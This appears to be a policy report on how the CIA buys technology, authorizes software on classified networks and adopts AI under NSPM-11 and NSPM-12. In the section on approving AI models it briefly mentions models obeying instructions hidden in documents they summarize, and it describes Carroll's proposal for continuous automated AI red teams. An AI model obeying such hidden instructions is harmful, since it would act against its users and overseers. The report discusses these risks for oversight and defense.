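A *commercial solutions opening* is a way of choosing a company before signing a contract. The agency publishes a problem instead of a specification. Companies reply with short descriptions of what they have, the agency invites the best to demonstrate it, and the two sides then sign a contract or an other transaction. The method suits a buyer who knows what officers are struggling with but not what is on the market. The agency doesn't have to write a long specification, and companies don't have to write long bids. The drawback is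 that offers are hard to compare fairly. One company may offer software, another a service and a third a device, so officials have no common standard for judging them, and a losing company will find it hard to show that they chose wrongly.

It is not clear how far the CIA uses other transactions or commercial solutions openings. Section 3 of the CIA Act lets the agency use some of the Pentagon's title 10 powers, but not those covering these two methods, so the agency would need another legal basis. It may have one in the statute on the Director of National Intelligence, which contains a paragraph on other transaction authority, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US law. Section 8 of the CIA Act might also provide one.

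The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a provision to strengthen the power of the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, to make agreements for research and prototypes. The provision did not cover the CIA. In December 2025 Congress amended the section of the CIA Act on purchasing, but only to correct a cross-reference, so the CIA's faster buying since then did not come from a new power in that section.

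### Fewer reviews and lower-level decisions

Fragogiannis was director of contracts and senior procurement executive at DARPA, according to ExecutiveGov. DARPA funds risky research and, as Doubleday pointed out, often uses unconventional purchasing powers, so her appointment suggests that the CIA wants to use them too. This is only limited evidence, because buying research differs from buying a product that thousands of officers will depend on.

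She gave her clearest public account of the reforms at the August conference panel. According to GovCIO Media, she said the CIA had cut the number of reviews a purchase goes through and encouraged staff to look for steps to streamline. She gave both as reasons for the drop she claimed in average purchase time. She also described a change of attitude, toward being "more comfortable operating in the gray" and away from established processes that "can overbuild compliance".

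Each review delays a purchase, even if the reviewer approves it. If five reviewers must sign in turn and each takes three weeks to get to the file, the purchase waits fifteen weeks. Removing two reviewers saves six weeks. The CIA would lose little by dropping a second check of a contract's formatting, but a lawyer's check on who will own the data, or a price analyst's check on whether another agency pays half as much, may be worth a three-week wait. Fragogiannis did not say which reviews the CIA had removed.

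Ratcliffe also wants to push decisions down to the people closest to the problem. The CIA Act lets the agency's head delegate most purchasing decisions to any officer, but it reserves some. Until December 2023, the reserved decisions covered advance payments and two kinds of purchase, according to the text reproduced in FindLaw's *Procurement authorities*. Since then, the law has reserved the agency head's decisions under the title 10 sections on competition, as the amendment notes at Counsel Stack show. Only the director, the deputy director or the "Executive of the Agency" can make them.

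This restriction on delegation may have only a modest effect. Title 10 leaves many decisions about competition to lower officials. The CIA Act also allows the agency's head to decide for a whole class of purchases at once. Ratcliffe could, for example, sign one decision covering a type of translation software, and contracting officers could then buy such products without going back to him each time. Where the act requires written findings to justify a decision, the agency has to keep them for at least six years. An inspector could therefore check later how broadly the director had defined such classes, but a company or a journalist could not.

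The CIA has tried to streamline its buying before. In 2021 Augustine described her own strategic framework for buying "at the speed of mission", a phrase Ratcliffe also used in 2026. By his account, purchases were still slow when he arrived in 2025, so her framework either did too little or lapsed. The CIA has not said what it learned from the attempt.

The secrecy of the new rules is a practical problem for sellers as well as for outside critics. The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion piece by a former federal official, says that startups used to find contracting so slow and opaque that many walked away. Cutting reviews may fix the slowness, but a company still can't look up how much a contracting officer may spend without higher approval, which reviews remain, how long vetting takes, or when the agency will choose one kind of agreement over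 another. Publishing these details wouldn't reveal a source or an operation, and the Defense Innovation Unit tells companies how long its prototypes take. The 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act might help by requiring the intelligence agencies to write a strategy for acquiring emerging technology, though they may not publish all of it.

### When the money arrives

Even if a contracting officer finishes everything on time, there may be no money for the purchase. The federal financial year begins on 1 October, often before Congress has passed a budget. Congress then usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies for some weeks or months at roughly the previous year's level. These resolutions generally bar agencies from starting new programs, which can delay a first purchase from a new company.

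Software makes the problem worse because companies sell it by the year. Tammy Griffith, the NSA's senior acquisition executive, said at the August panel that vendors who want to be paid for a full year don't like being paid for 87 days. "So I have a cash flow problem," she said. The NSA now schedules such awards for January, when it is more likely to have a full year's budget. It also times the first purchase so that renewals fall at a convenient time.

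Starting a subscription in January instead of October makes it more likely that full-year funding will be in place, but doesn't guarantee it. For the 2024 and 2025 financial years, Congress did not settle full-year funding until March. An agency that moves an existing subscription from October to January also has to pay for the three months in between, perhaps with a short extension. The CIA has not said whether it follows the NSA's schedule. It can receive money from other agencies and spend it without the limits attached to the original budget, under a power set out in CustomsMobile's *General authorities*. That could help if the Pentagon wants the same tool and has money left, but not if Congress has yet to fund any agency.

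The company also has to plan beyond the first year. At the same panel, Colonel Timothy Trimailo, who directs the Space Force's Commercial Space Office, said every company he had talked to wanted a "program of record", an established program with its own place in the budget. He would like to drop the term and buy a changing mix of commercial services for each mission. This would make it easier for the government to replace a product that has fallen behind. But a startup would have to win its place again at each renewal, which would make it harder to borrow money or hire staff based on a government contract.

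### In-Q-Tel and its agreement with the Pentagon

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 to close what Fortune (2025) called "a perceived innovation gap" between the security agencies and Silicon Valley. In-Q-Tel invests in young companies and assesses whether their technology would suit the agencies. Part of its purpose is to give startups money and technical scrutiny before any agency is ready to sign a large contract. An In-Q-Tel investment is not a CIA purchase and does not guarantee one.

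In-Q-Tel's best-known successes are Palantir, which makes data analysis software, and the weapons maker Anduril. Smaller successes are often harder to discuss. A businessman named Hadrovic, whose product, the Molar Mic, benefited from an In-Q-Tel investment in 2009, told Fortune that the device would not exist without In-Q-Tel, but he would not say who buys it. Such secrecy is a drawback for a young company, which normally attracts new customers by naming existing ones.

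Steve Bowsher, In-Q-Tel's chief executive, said in Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) that it would concentrate on a smaller number of big investments in areas such as autonomy, critical infrastructure and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack). The CIA still lists AI and cyber among the fields in which In-Q-Tel looks for companies on its behalf. Even so, a startup outside the favored areas may face stiffer competition than it would have a few years ago.

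In October 2026, the Pentagon's critical technologies office announced an agreement to work more closely with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, according to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026), a department release republished by Newsroom America. In-Q-Tel will look for promising companies and examine their technology in six areas: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy such as lasers, and hypersonic weapons. The Pentagon will find military sponsors for the products that pass. Joint pilot programs were due to begin within weeks.

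Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary responsible, set a benchmark of 12 months for moving validated commercial prototypes into field evaluations with the combatant commands. The CIA's six months should end in a purchase, whereas a command may decide not to buy the prototype it evaluates.

The release describes the duties of In-Q-Tel and the Pentagon but not the CIA's. The CIA may benefit from seeing which products pass military trials, and companies may gain a second customer without a second technical examination. But In-Q-Tel now has to search for lasers and hypersonic technology as well as tools for intelligence officers. Unless In-Q-Tel grows, it could give the CIA less attention.

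### A startup with a translation tool

Suppose a twenty-person company sells software that transcribes and translates recorded speech, including several dialects that its competitors handle badly. Americans founded it, a European fund owns a tenth of it, and nobody on the staff has a security clearance. It submits the CIA's contact form on 1 June. The company and dates are invented, but the table marks which times come from officials.

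| Step | Time in the example | Is a time public? |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA replies to the form | By 16 July | Yes: within 45 days, if interested |
| An office states a need for the tool | 1 August | No |
| The CIA vets the company | August and September | No |
| The office tests the tool and agrees terms | October to January | No |
| The two sides sign | 1 February | Only as a goal: six months for most purchases |
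| The CIA authorizes the software | After signing | No current time |

In August the vetting staff ask who the European fund's investors are and whether the fund has a seat on the board or can see the customer list. The startup may be able to solve the problem by changing the fund's rights, but the fund has to agree. If the CIA has already vetted the startup for another office, this step could be limited to a check for recent changes.

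The type of contract depends on what the CIA wants done. If officers want the product exactly as the company sells it, the agency can use the lighter rules for commercial purchases. If the tool must first be adapted to another dialect, an "other transaction" agreement would let the CIA pay for a trial with, say, fifty analysts before it commits to buying it for thousands. If the choice of dialect would reveal an operation, the CIA may buy without advertising the contract, and either get security clearances for a few of the startup's engineers or have its own staff adapt the tool.

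If the CIA signed on 1 February, it would meet its six-month goal exactly. The startup would count eight months, because it started on 1 June. If the contract had to wait until 1 March for Congress to pass a full-year budget, the purchase would take seven months by the CIA's count and nine by the startup's. The startup would have to pay its staff throughout, and analysts would still be unable to use the tool on a classified network on the day of signing.

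## How new software gets permission to run on classified networks

A signed contract gives the CIA the right to use a product, but officers can't run it until an official accepts the risk of having it on the network. New software could leak secrets, let an intruder in or disrupt other systems, and a contracting officer has no authority to accept those risks. Ratcliffe said security authorization took at least nine months before his reforms. If it takes nine months, officers can't use the tool from the translation startup that signs on 1 February until 1 November.

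### The six steps

The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government. The intelligence agencies apply their own version under ICD 503, an ODNI directive titled *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management* that has been in force since October 2024. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the steps work in practice, mostly in the military.

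The agency first rates the system by how much harm a breach could do. ICD 503 has three levels: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. A tool that transcribes intercepted phone calls would probably get a high rating, because a leak could reveal whose calls the CIA can hear.

Next the agency chooses controls, which are security requirements such as a second proof of identity at login or a record of who played each recording. NIST's catalog has more than 1,000 of them, and most military and intelligence systems need several hundred.

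Engineers then build in the controls, which can mean changing the product, and collect evidence that they work. Commercial software often contacts its maker's servers to check a license or fetch updates, and it can't do that from an isolated Top Secret network. The startup might have to write a version that works without the connection.

An assessor tests the result by reading documents, interviewing staff and inspecting the system. Under ICD 503, the assessor can't also be the authorizing official, the person who approves it. The authorizing official must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer. At the CIA, that officer's staff now appears to belong to DMS. The official weighs the remaining risk against the value of the tool, then authorizes it, with or without conditions, or refuses. A condition might limit the translation tool to fifty analysts until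 the startup fixes a flaw.

Finally, the agency monitors the system for as long as it runs, because both the software and the methods of attackers change.

ICD 503 limits how far the CIA can simplify approval. A system needs separate approval for each network where it will run, whether Top Secret, Secret or unclassified. Ratcliffe wants decisions made at the lowest possible level, but a delegate may approve a system only if a breach would do no more than moderate harm. The authorizing official must approve more sensitive systems.

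### What NSPM-12 changed

On 12 June 2026, a week after his memorandum on AI, President Trump issued NSPM-12, the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). It covers the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and similar work. It replaced a 1990 directive and the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022). The 2022 memorandum had given the NSA's director some powers over these systems that other officials held over civilian ones.

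The Committee on National Security Systems is now the main rule-maker. Its members represent the Pentagon, ODNI, the White House budget office and the NSA. The CIA has no seat but can recommend an adviser, and it must follow the committee's directives. NIST's standards apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee or the NSA's director can order an agency to respond to a threat, for example by disconnecting a system.

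NSPM-12 sets no deadline for authorizing software. Congress has required deadlines for cloud-hosted systems at the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but Carroll notes that the law does not bind officials who approve systems for the intelligence agencies. The memorandum's common standards might eventually help agencies trust each other's tests. The memorandum also leaves the CIA some room to object, because measures that carry it out must not impede intelligence activities.

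### Why it took so long

Ratcliffe gave no reason for the nine months, and Carroll found no government-wide figures for comparison. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects, in which authorization took up to 36 months.

Much of the delay for newcomers comes before testing, because they don't know which official has authority over their product, which security controls that official cares about, or what form the evidence should take. This should be less of a problem at the CIA than in the military. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials. Carroll says intelligence agencies can move faster because each has a single process and one office. But a startup without a clearance may be unable to read the requirements.

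More delays can come later in the process. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Assessors often understand the paperwork but not the technology, and some ask cloud customers for documents about physical hardware that are irrelevant to a cloud system. If a file lacks something the official expected, the official sends it back to the company, and it then has to rejoin the queue. Officials also have good reason to be cautious, because they are held responsible for breaches but usually not for delays.

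The CIA's old sequence probably added to the delay. According to Ratcliffe, the agency assessed a product's security after buying it, so a company could learn very late what it had to change. If the CIA listed its most important security controls when it asked for offers and started testing during the trial, part of the nine months would overlap with the time spent on the purchase. But the agency would sometimes pay to test products it then decided not to buy.

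In February the CIA promised a "streamlined IT authorization process" but did not describe it. The existing rules and ODNI's recent work offer four ways to save time, and the CIA may be using any of them.

### Reusing earlier work

*Another agency's assessment.* ICD 503 requires intelligence agencies to accept one another's assessments, as far as practical, without repeating the tests. If the NSA had already tested the startup's tool, the CIA could skip most of the testing step. The CIA's official could still ask for more tests, and the directive recommends testing whatever differs in the new setting. For example, the NSA might have tested the tool with twenty linguists in one building, while the CIA wants to give it to thousands of officers, some of them overseas.

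In the military, officials often decline to reuse assessments. Carroll found that they want different controls and documents, and that nobody rewards them for relying on a colleague's work. If two intelligence agencies disagree, ODNI's chief information officer can mediate, but can only make a recommendation to the head of the objecting agency.

Carroll also found that officials sometimes don't know a reusable assessment exists. ODNI's new shared repository should help with that. In *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*, a press release of 26 March 2026, ODNI announced that it had launched a repository of authorizations for all the intelligence agencies and so ended duplicate assessments. It gave no figures for how many systems the repository covers or how much time it has saved. The claim to have ended duplication may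 be too strong, because ICD 503 still lets each official order new tests.

Entries can also go out of date. An entry from March won't include a flaw that researchers found in June or a version that the company released in July. And a large collection of assessments is a list of known weaknesses in the agencies' software, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

*Inherited cloud controls.* A tool can inherit many of its controls from the cloud it runs on. The cloud's operator has already shown that it guards the building, encrypts the disks and checks users' identities, so the tool's maker doesn't have to show it again. Software designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80 percent of its controls, according to Carroll. If a tool needs 400 controls, its maker would then have fewer than 80 to build and test.

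Mistakes tend to happen where the operator's responsibility ends and the customer's begins. Even an excellent cloud login system won't help if the tool's administrator gives every user access to every recording. Each side may also assume the other is handling a task. Products written for an ordinary office server, or for a device an officer carries, inherit much less of their security.

An ordinary authorization can last up to three years, but it reflects the system as it was on the day of the test. With continuous monitoring, automated tools constantly check settings, versions and known flaws, and the official can allow updates without reviewing each one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began working this way in 2018, with approval for its method of building and testing software instead of for each version. This speeds up later versions but not the first.

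Monitoring tools find only the problems they are set up to detect, such as a missing patch. A new kind of attack can get past them, and if the agency has dropped its periodic reviews, nobody may look at the system as a whole for years. Agencies have also been slow to set up monitoring. It became a formal requirement in 2014, but Congress's auditors were still urging three civilian agencies to put it fully in place when Edwards (2026) wrote *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*.

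An observer quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* saw NSPM-12 as a move to "machine-readable oversight", which would require agencies to have better data from their systems and cleaner inventories. The memorandum requires less than that, namely a machine-readable portal for the committee's guidance and a set of government-wide performance measures.

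### Why AI models are harder to approve

The authorization process suits software that changes slowly and does the same thing each time. A company may replace an AI model every few months, and a new model can be better on average but worse at an important task. The startup's next version might handle most Arabic more accurately but start omitting numbers in one dialect.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive known as ICD 505, requires agencies to keep testing their AI for unexpected shifts in performance. They must also give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. NSPM-11 calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The CIA could then test a new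 model before switching to it, but officers would have to keep using the old one, with its known faults, during the testing.

ICD 505 takes many of its risk rules from a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum (*Speed Over Caution*, Small Wars Journal, 2026), so ODNI will probably have to rewrite parts of the directive. Until it does, an official approving an AI tool may not know which of those rules still apply.

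A fixed checklist also doesn't capture how a model behaves. An assessor can confirm that the model sits behind a login and that the system records its answers, but neither check shows that the answers are right or that the model will ignore an instruction hidden in a document it is summarizing. Carroll points out that companies can't produce the usual security documents for some AI models because of how those models work.

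Carroll proposes that once a system meets its most important controls, agencies stop working through the rest as a checklist and use automated AI "red teams" to attack the system continuously. These would test what the system does, and could make far more attempts than human testers. But a red team that finds no flaws may have missed some, and Carroll accepts that people might trust its results too readily. Congress has moved in a similar direction by calling for risk-based testing of AI in the 2026 Intelligence Authorization Act, according to *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*, a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government.

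Classification levels cause a different problem, because a model trained on classified documents may reproduce them in its output. Under ICD 505, each agency has to decide whether a model could reasonably reveal classified material it has been given. If so, everything the model produces normally takes the highest classification and tightest restrictions of that material. If the CIA trained the translation model on Top Secret transcripts and decided it could reveal them, even its translation of a newspaper article would be Top Secret by default, and an officer couldn't send it to a colleague on a Secret network.

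One solution is to keep a separate copy of the model on each network and train it only on material at that network's classification level or below. This is fairly safe, but each copy needs its own computers, tests and approval. Another is to train the model only on unclassified material and let it look up documents that the user already has permission to read. That requires accurate access labels, which the data sprint is meant to improve, and a model that doesn't carry what it reads for one user over to the next.

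### The cloud beneath the software

The CIA buys commercial cloud services for all 18 intelligence agencies. In 2013 it signed a $600 million contract, called C2S, with Amazon Web Services, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). The CIA's *C2E CSP Statement of Work* (2020), a draft for the next contract, describes C2S as a single-company service for data up to Top Secret, including material under extra restrictions to protect its source. In November 2020 the CIA chose Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for the next contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), which ended Amazon's position as sole supplier.

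NSPM-12 requires the committee to ask companies that host national security systems for recommended security settings. But the CIA and the committee must negotiate how the memorandum applies to the CIA's existing cloud service, so the CIA may keep more of its own rules than other agencies can.

Many intelligence systems still run in the agencies' own data centers. At the June conference, Amazon offered up to $1 billion in credits, available through October 2030, to agencies that move such systems to its cloud under C2E. Channel Dive reported that agencies earn the credits by reaching milestones in the move. Divided evenly among the 18 agencies, the full amount would be about $56 million each over more than four years. Amazon has also said it will invest up to $50 billion in computing for the government.

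The credits would help most during a move to the cloud, when an agency is paying for both the old data center and the new cloud. Moving can also speed up later authorizations, because tools in the cloud inherit its controls. ODNI says that sharing classified commercial cloud data centers with the Pentagon cut costs in half and will ultimately save hundreds of millions of dollars.

Each system that moves to Amazon becomes harder to move anywhere else, although Amazon presents the credits as a way out of "rigid vendor lock-in" in older systems. Engineers may rewrite the system around Amazon's databases, and copying a large collection to another company is slow and expensive. Security authorization also makes switching harder. A tool that inherits 80 percent of its controls from Amazon's cloud would need new evidence for all of them on Microsoft's or Google's. When the credits end in 2030, the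 CIA could be paying full price with few practical alternatives. An outage at Amazon could also stop many of its tools at once. The government's reliance on AI companies raises similar concerns, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes AI as a technology that the country "cannot easily walk away from".

The other four C2E suppliers give the CIA some protection, provided it can switch. It could compare the companies' long-term prices without counting the credits, and keep its data in formats that any of them can read. It could also run its most important tools on two clouds, though it would have to pay for both and get both approved.

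An Amazon employee told Carroll that approvals for the separate classified versions of the company's cloud take so long that they hold back more secure designs. Amazon would profit from faster approvals, but the complaint is plausible because each version needs its own approval.

At the same conference, Amazon launched a Secret-level cloud meant to cut the time cleared contractors need to set up a classified system from months to days. A cleared company could build a tool there before offering it to the CIA, but the agency would still have to authorize the tool on its own networks. The translation startup couldn't use this cloud because it has no clearance.

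### When a fast change breaks things

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects computers against intruders. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. The update was a small file to help Falcon recognize new attacks. CrowdStrike sent such files to all its customers at once to protect them quickly. This one required 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, and a fault in the company's checking software kept it from catching the error. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

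Customers who had carefully approved Falcon were no safer than the rest, because the file changed how the program behaved without changing the version they had approved. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them. An agency can also test each update on a few machines first on a classified network. It has more reason than most companies to do this, because anyone who repairs a crashed computer there needs a clearance and access to the room.

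Delaying authorization can also be dangerous, and officials rarely have to answer for the harm it causes. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while "critical fixes" were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorization. This is one person's account, without details that anyone could check.

One way to balance the two dangers is to install updates faster when the risk of waiting is greater. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian agencies to do this for security flaws (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The order doesn't cover the CIA, but the agency could follow the same principle. If intruders are already using a flaw, the fix might go to a test group within hours and to everyone the next day, while a routine update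 waits for full testing.

Ratcliffe said in June that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". If an update crashes machines, the agency can restore the previous version, as long as it has kept it. But it can't make a source's name secret again after a tool has exposed it, so it should shorten other tests before the ones that check who can read which data.

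## How the CIA chooses and uses AI systems

Once the CIA has bought and authorized an AI tool, its officers must decide how much work to give it and how much to trust the results. Most public information about this comes from a speech Deputy Director Michael Ellis gave in Washington on 9 April 2026, hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which directs the CIA and other national security agencies to get the newest AI models quickly and from several companies.

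### More than 300 projects

Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The number is hard to interpret. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of Politico's article on the speech, reports that the agency tested 300 projects in fields such as translation and processing large datasets. Legaltech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA’s AI Frontier* (2026), an enthusiastic account by someone who attended, calls the projects active. A trial with five analysts and a translation service open to the whole agency would each count as one project. None of these accounts reports how many trials became everyday tools or how many the CIA dropped.

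In September, Ellis said AI could cut some tasks from hundreds of hours to hours and help analysts find connections in large collections of intelligence. That is plausible for work such as translating or sorting documents, but CyberScoop reported no example or measurement to support the claim.

The agency has also added a fourth part to its official AI strategy. Lakshmi Raman, its chief AI officer, said the new part covers the CIA's core missions of analysis, collection, covert action and counterintelligence, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says*. The older parts include understanding what adversaries can do with AI. Ellis said the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, which can cover subjects such as semiconductors and cloud computing. NSPM-11 has since made foreign AI a priority for all the intelligence agencies.

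### The first report generated by AI

Ellis also said in April that the CIA had recently produced an intelligence report with AI for the first time. Press accounts differ on how much of it the AI did. Defense One and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the agency had used AI to generate a report. Politico called the report "autonomous", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarized Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), published eight days after the speech, made the strongest claim in its headline and opening sentence, but later said only that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement. The host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, called the report "AI-assisted".

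None of these accounts quotes Ellis's description of the report, so "autonomous" may be his word or Politico's. The claim that no human took part has the least support. It appeared last and fits poorly with the rest of the speech, in which Ellis said people would make the key decisions. Even if software wrote every word, someone probably chose the subject, gave the software access to the sources and decided to issue the report.

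It is also unclear what kind of report this was. Legaltech Monitor called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's spying division. Reports from that directorate normally pass on what a source said, with a note on the source's access and reliability, and leave most of the interpretation to analysts. Putting a case officer's notes into that format is a much smaller step than judging whether a foreign government is about to fall. But this detail comes from one attendee, whose post also calls Ellis's doubling of technology reporting a "200% Increase", so it may be wrong. The public accounts omit the report's subject, the model, the sources it drew on, who, if anyone, checked it, whether a policymaker read it and whether it was right.

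### From coworkers to teams of agents

Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the CIA's analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions at the top of an assessment. They would also edit for clarity, test conclusions, flag trends and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Those standards require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, state their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption and consider other explanations.

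Some of these jobs are much riskier than others. If a coworker points out that a draft never describes its main source, the analyst can see at once whether that is true. A key judgment drafted by the coworker is harder to check. Choosing which three of forty findings belong at the top, and how strongly to word them, is a large part of an analyst's thinking, although Ellis said that the tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

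He said that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with many steps. Companies already use such agents, so the CIA probably needs the decade more for security, training and trust than for invention. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) were more cautious about the technology itself in *Emergent Intelligence*, published in the CIA's journal. Two of them were strategists in the agency's digital directorate. They wrote that their ideas relied heavily on substantial advances in AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets.

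According to SCSP, the CIA wants this change to free officers from routine sifting so they can spend more time on critical thinking and mentoring. But supervising agents also takes time. An officer with ten agents that each produce five drafts a day would have less than ten minutes to check each draft, even with no other work. The officer would have to check only a sample, use other software to check the drafts, or ask the agents for less.

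### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update how they buy AI. The changes are meant to allow "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from multiple vendors, so that national security staff no longer have worse tools than the public. This gap can easily arise because a company can release a model to the public as soon as it is ready, while an agency has to authorize it for each classified network.

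Agencies should adapt commercial or open-source AI from large and small suppliers. They may customize a model or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. They should share these tools with other agencies where possible.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system the agencies depend on. A company may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A model running on the CIA's own isolated network already meets much of these requirements because the supplier cannot reach it, but a model that officers use through the supplier's computers does not.

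Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance when an operation depends on the product, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring read the provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the text does not define a pattern of conduct, and it does not make such a limit in a contract grounds for termination by itself.

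The memorandum orders a new policy on AI in national security systems that is consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Each intelligence agency must then align its own rules with that policy and review them every year. NSPM-11 replaces NSM-25, President Biden's memorandum of October 2024.

### The autumn deadlines

The 90-day deadlines fell on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadlines on 3 October.

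| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Classified annex to the memorandum | Not stated |
| 3 September | Plan for secure computing, including a range for testing AI | The president's science adviser and the budget office |
| 3 September | New version of the directive on autonomous weapons | Pentagon |
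| 3 October | Faster purchasing of advanced models from several vendors | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies that do intelligence work |
| 3 October | Shared exchanges of data and models | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence, Energy Department and NSA |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence |
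| 3 October | AI training curriculum | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence |
| 3 October | First steps toward a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |

It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines. They could have finished much of the work without announcing it, because the annex is classified and the memorandum does not require agencies to publish their purchasing reviews and provides for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". Even a published policy would not show whether CIA officers had received newer models.

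The CIA's reorganization appears to have begun before the memorandum, although *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) presents the reorganizations at both the CIA and the NSA as responses to it. The CIA promoted its cyber center in October 2025 and announced its purchasing rules in February 2026, and Legaltech Monitor was already writing about the Office of Corporate Partnerships in May. The agency may have been able to meet much of the purchasing requirement by pointing to changes it had already made.

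### The case for the memorandum and the objections

The administration argues that the old rules slowed the agencies down while rivals advanced with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The new memorandum bars the agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

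The *Fact Sheet* does not explain how NSM-25 created dependence on single vendors. The old memorandum also did more than impose restrictions. Its full title, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* reproduces, begins with advancing American leadership in AI and ends with fostering the technology's safety, security and trustworthiness.

The privacy group EPIC objects mainly to the loss of detail. A framework issued with NSM-25 prohibited certain uses of AI, singled out high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little idea how. For example, a CIA officer who wanted to run a new tool over a database containing Americans' messages could look for that use in a list under the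 old framework, but the new memorandum tells the officer only that surveillance must be lawful, which was already true. The governance policy due in September, which did not exist when EPIC wrote, could answer this objection by supplying the missing detail.

EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because privacy law and the Constitution protect noncitizens in the United States too. The memorandum does not remove those protections, and it requires agencies to follow the law in carrying it out. But an official who reads only the memorandum might not realize that noncitizens' data also needs care.

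Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz, both senior fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave their own, more favorable assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen thinks the government is trying to manage its dependence on technology it did not build. Under Biden, testing of the most advanced models was voluntary and went through a civilian standards body. Trump's memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes reliability a condition of the contract. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main elements into law and pay for independent evaluation.

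Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, especially on human responsibility. He doubts that people will trust this administration to apply the accountability language, because it has behaved as if executive power had no limits. For the CIA, this distrust is a more serious problem than the wording, because outsiders cannot watch the agency use AI and must rely on officials to follow the rules and on Congress to check that they do.

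### Anthropic and the case for several vendors

In his April speech, Ellis said that the CIA must not lose its AI tools because of "the whims of a single company" and that it was looking to use several suppliers, Defense One reported. He did not name the company. Politico interpreted a similar remark, that private companies would not dictate the CIA's lawful use of their products, as criticism of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

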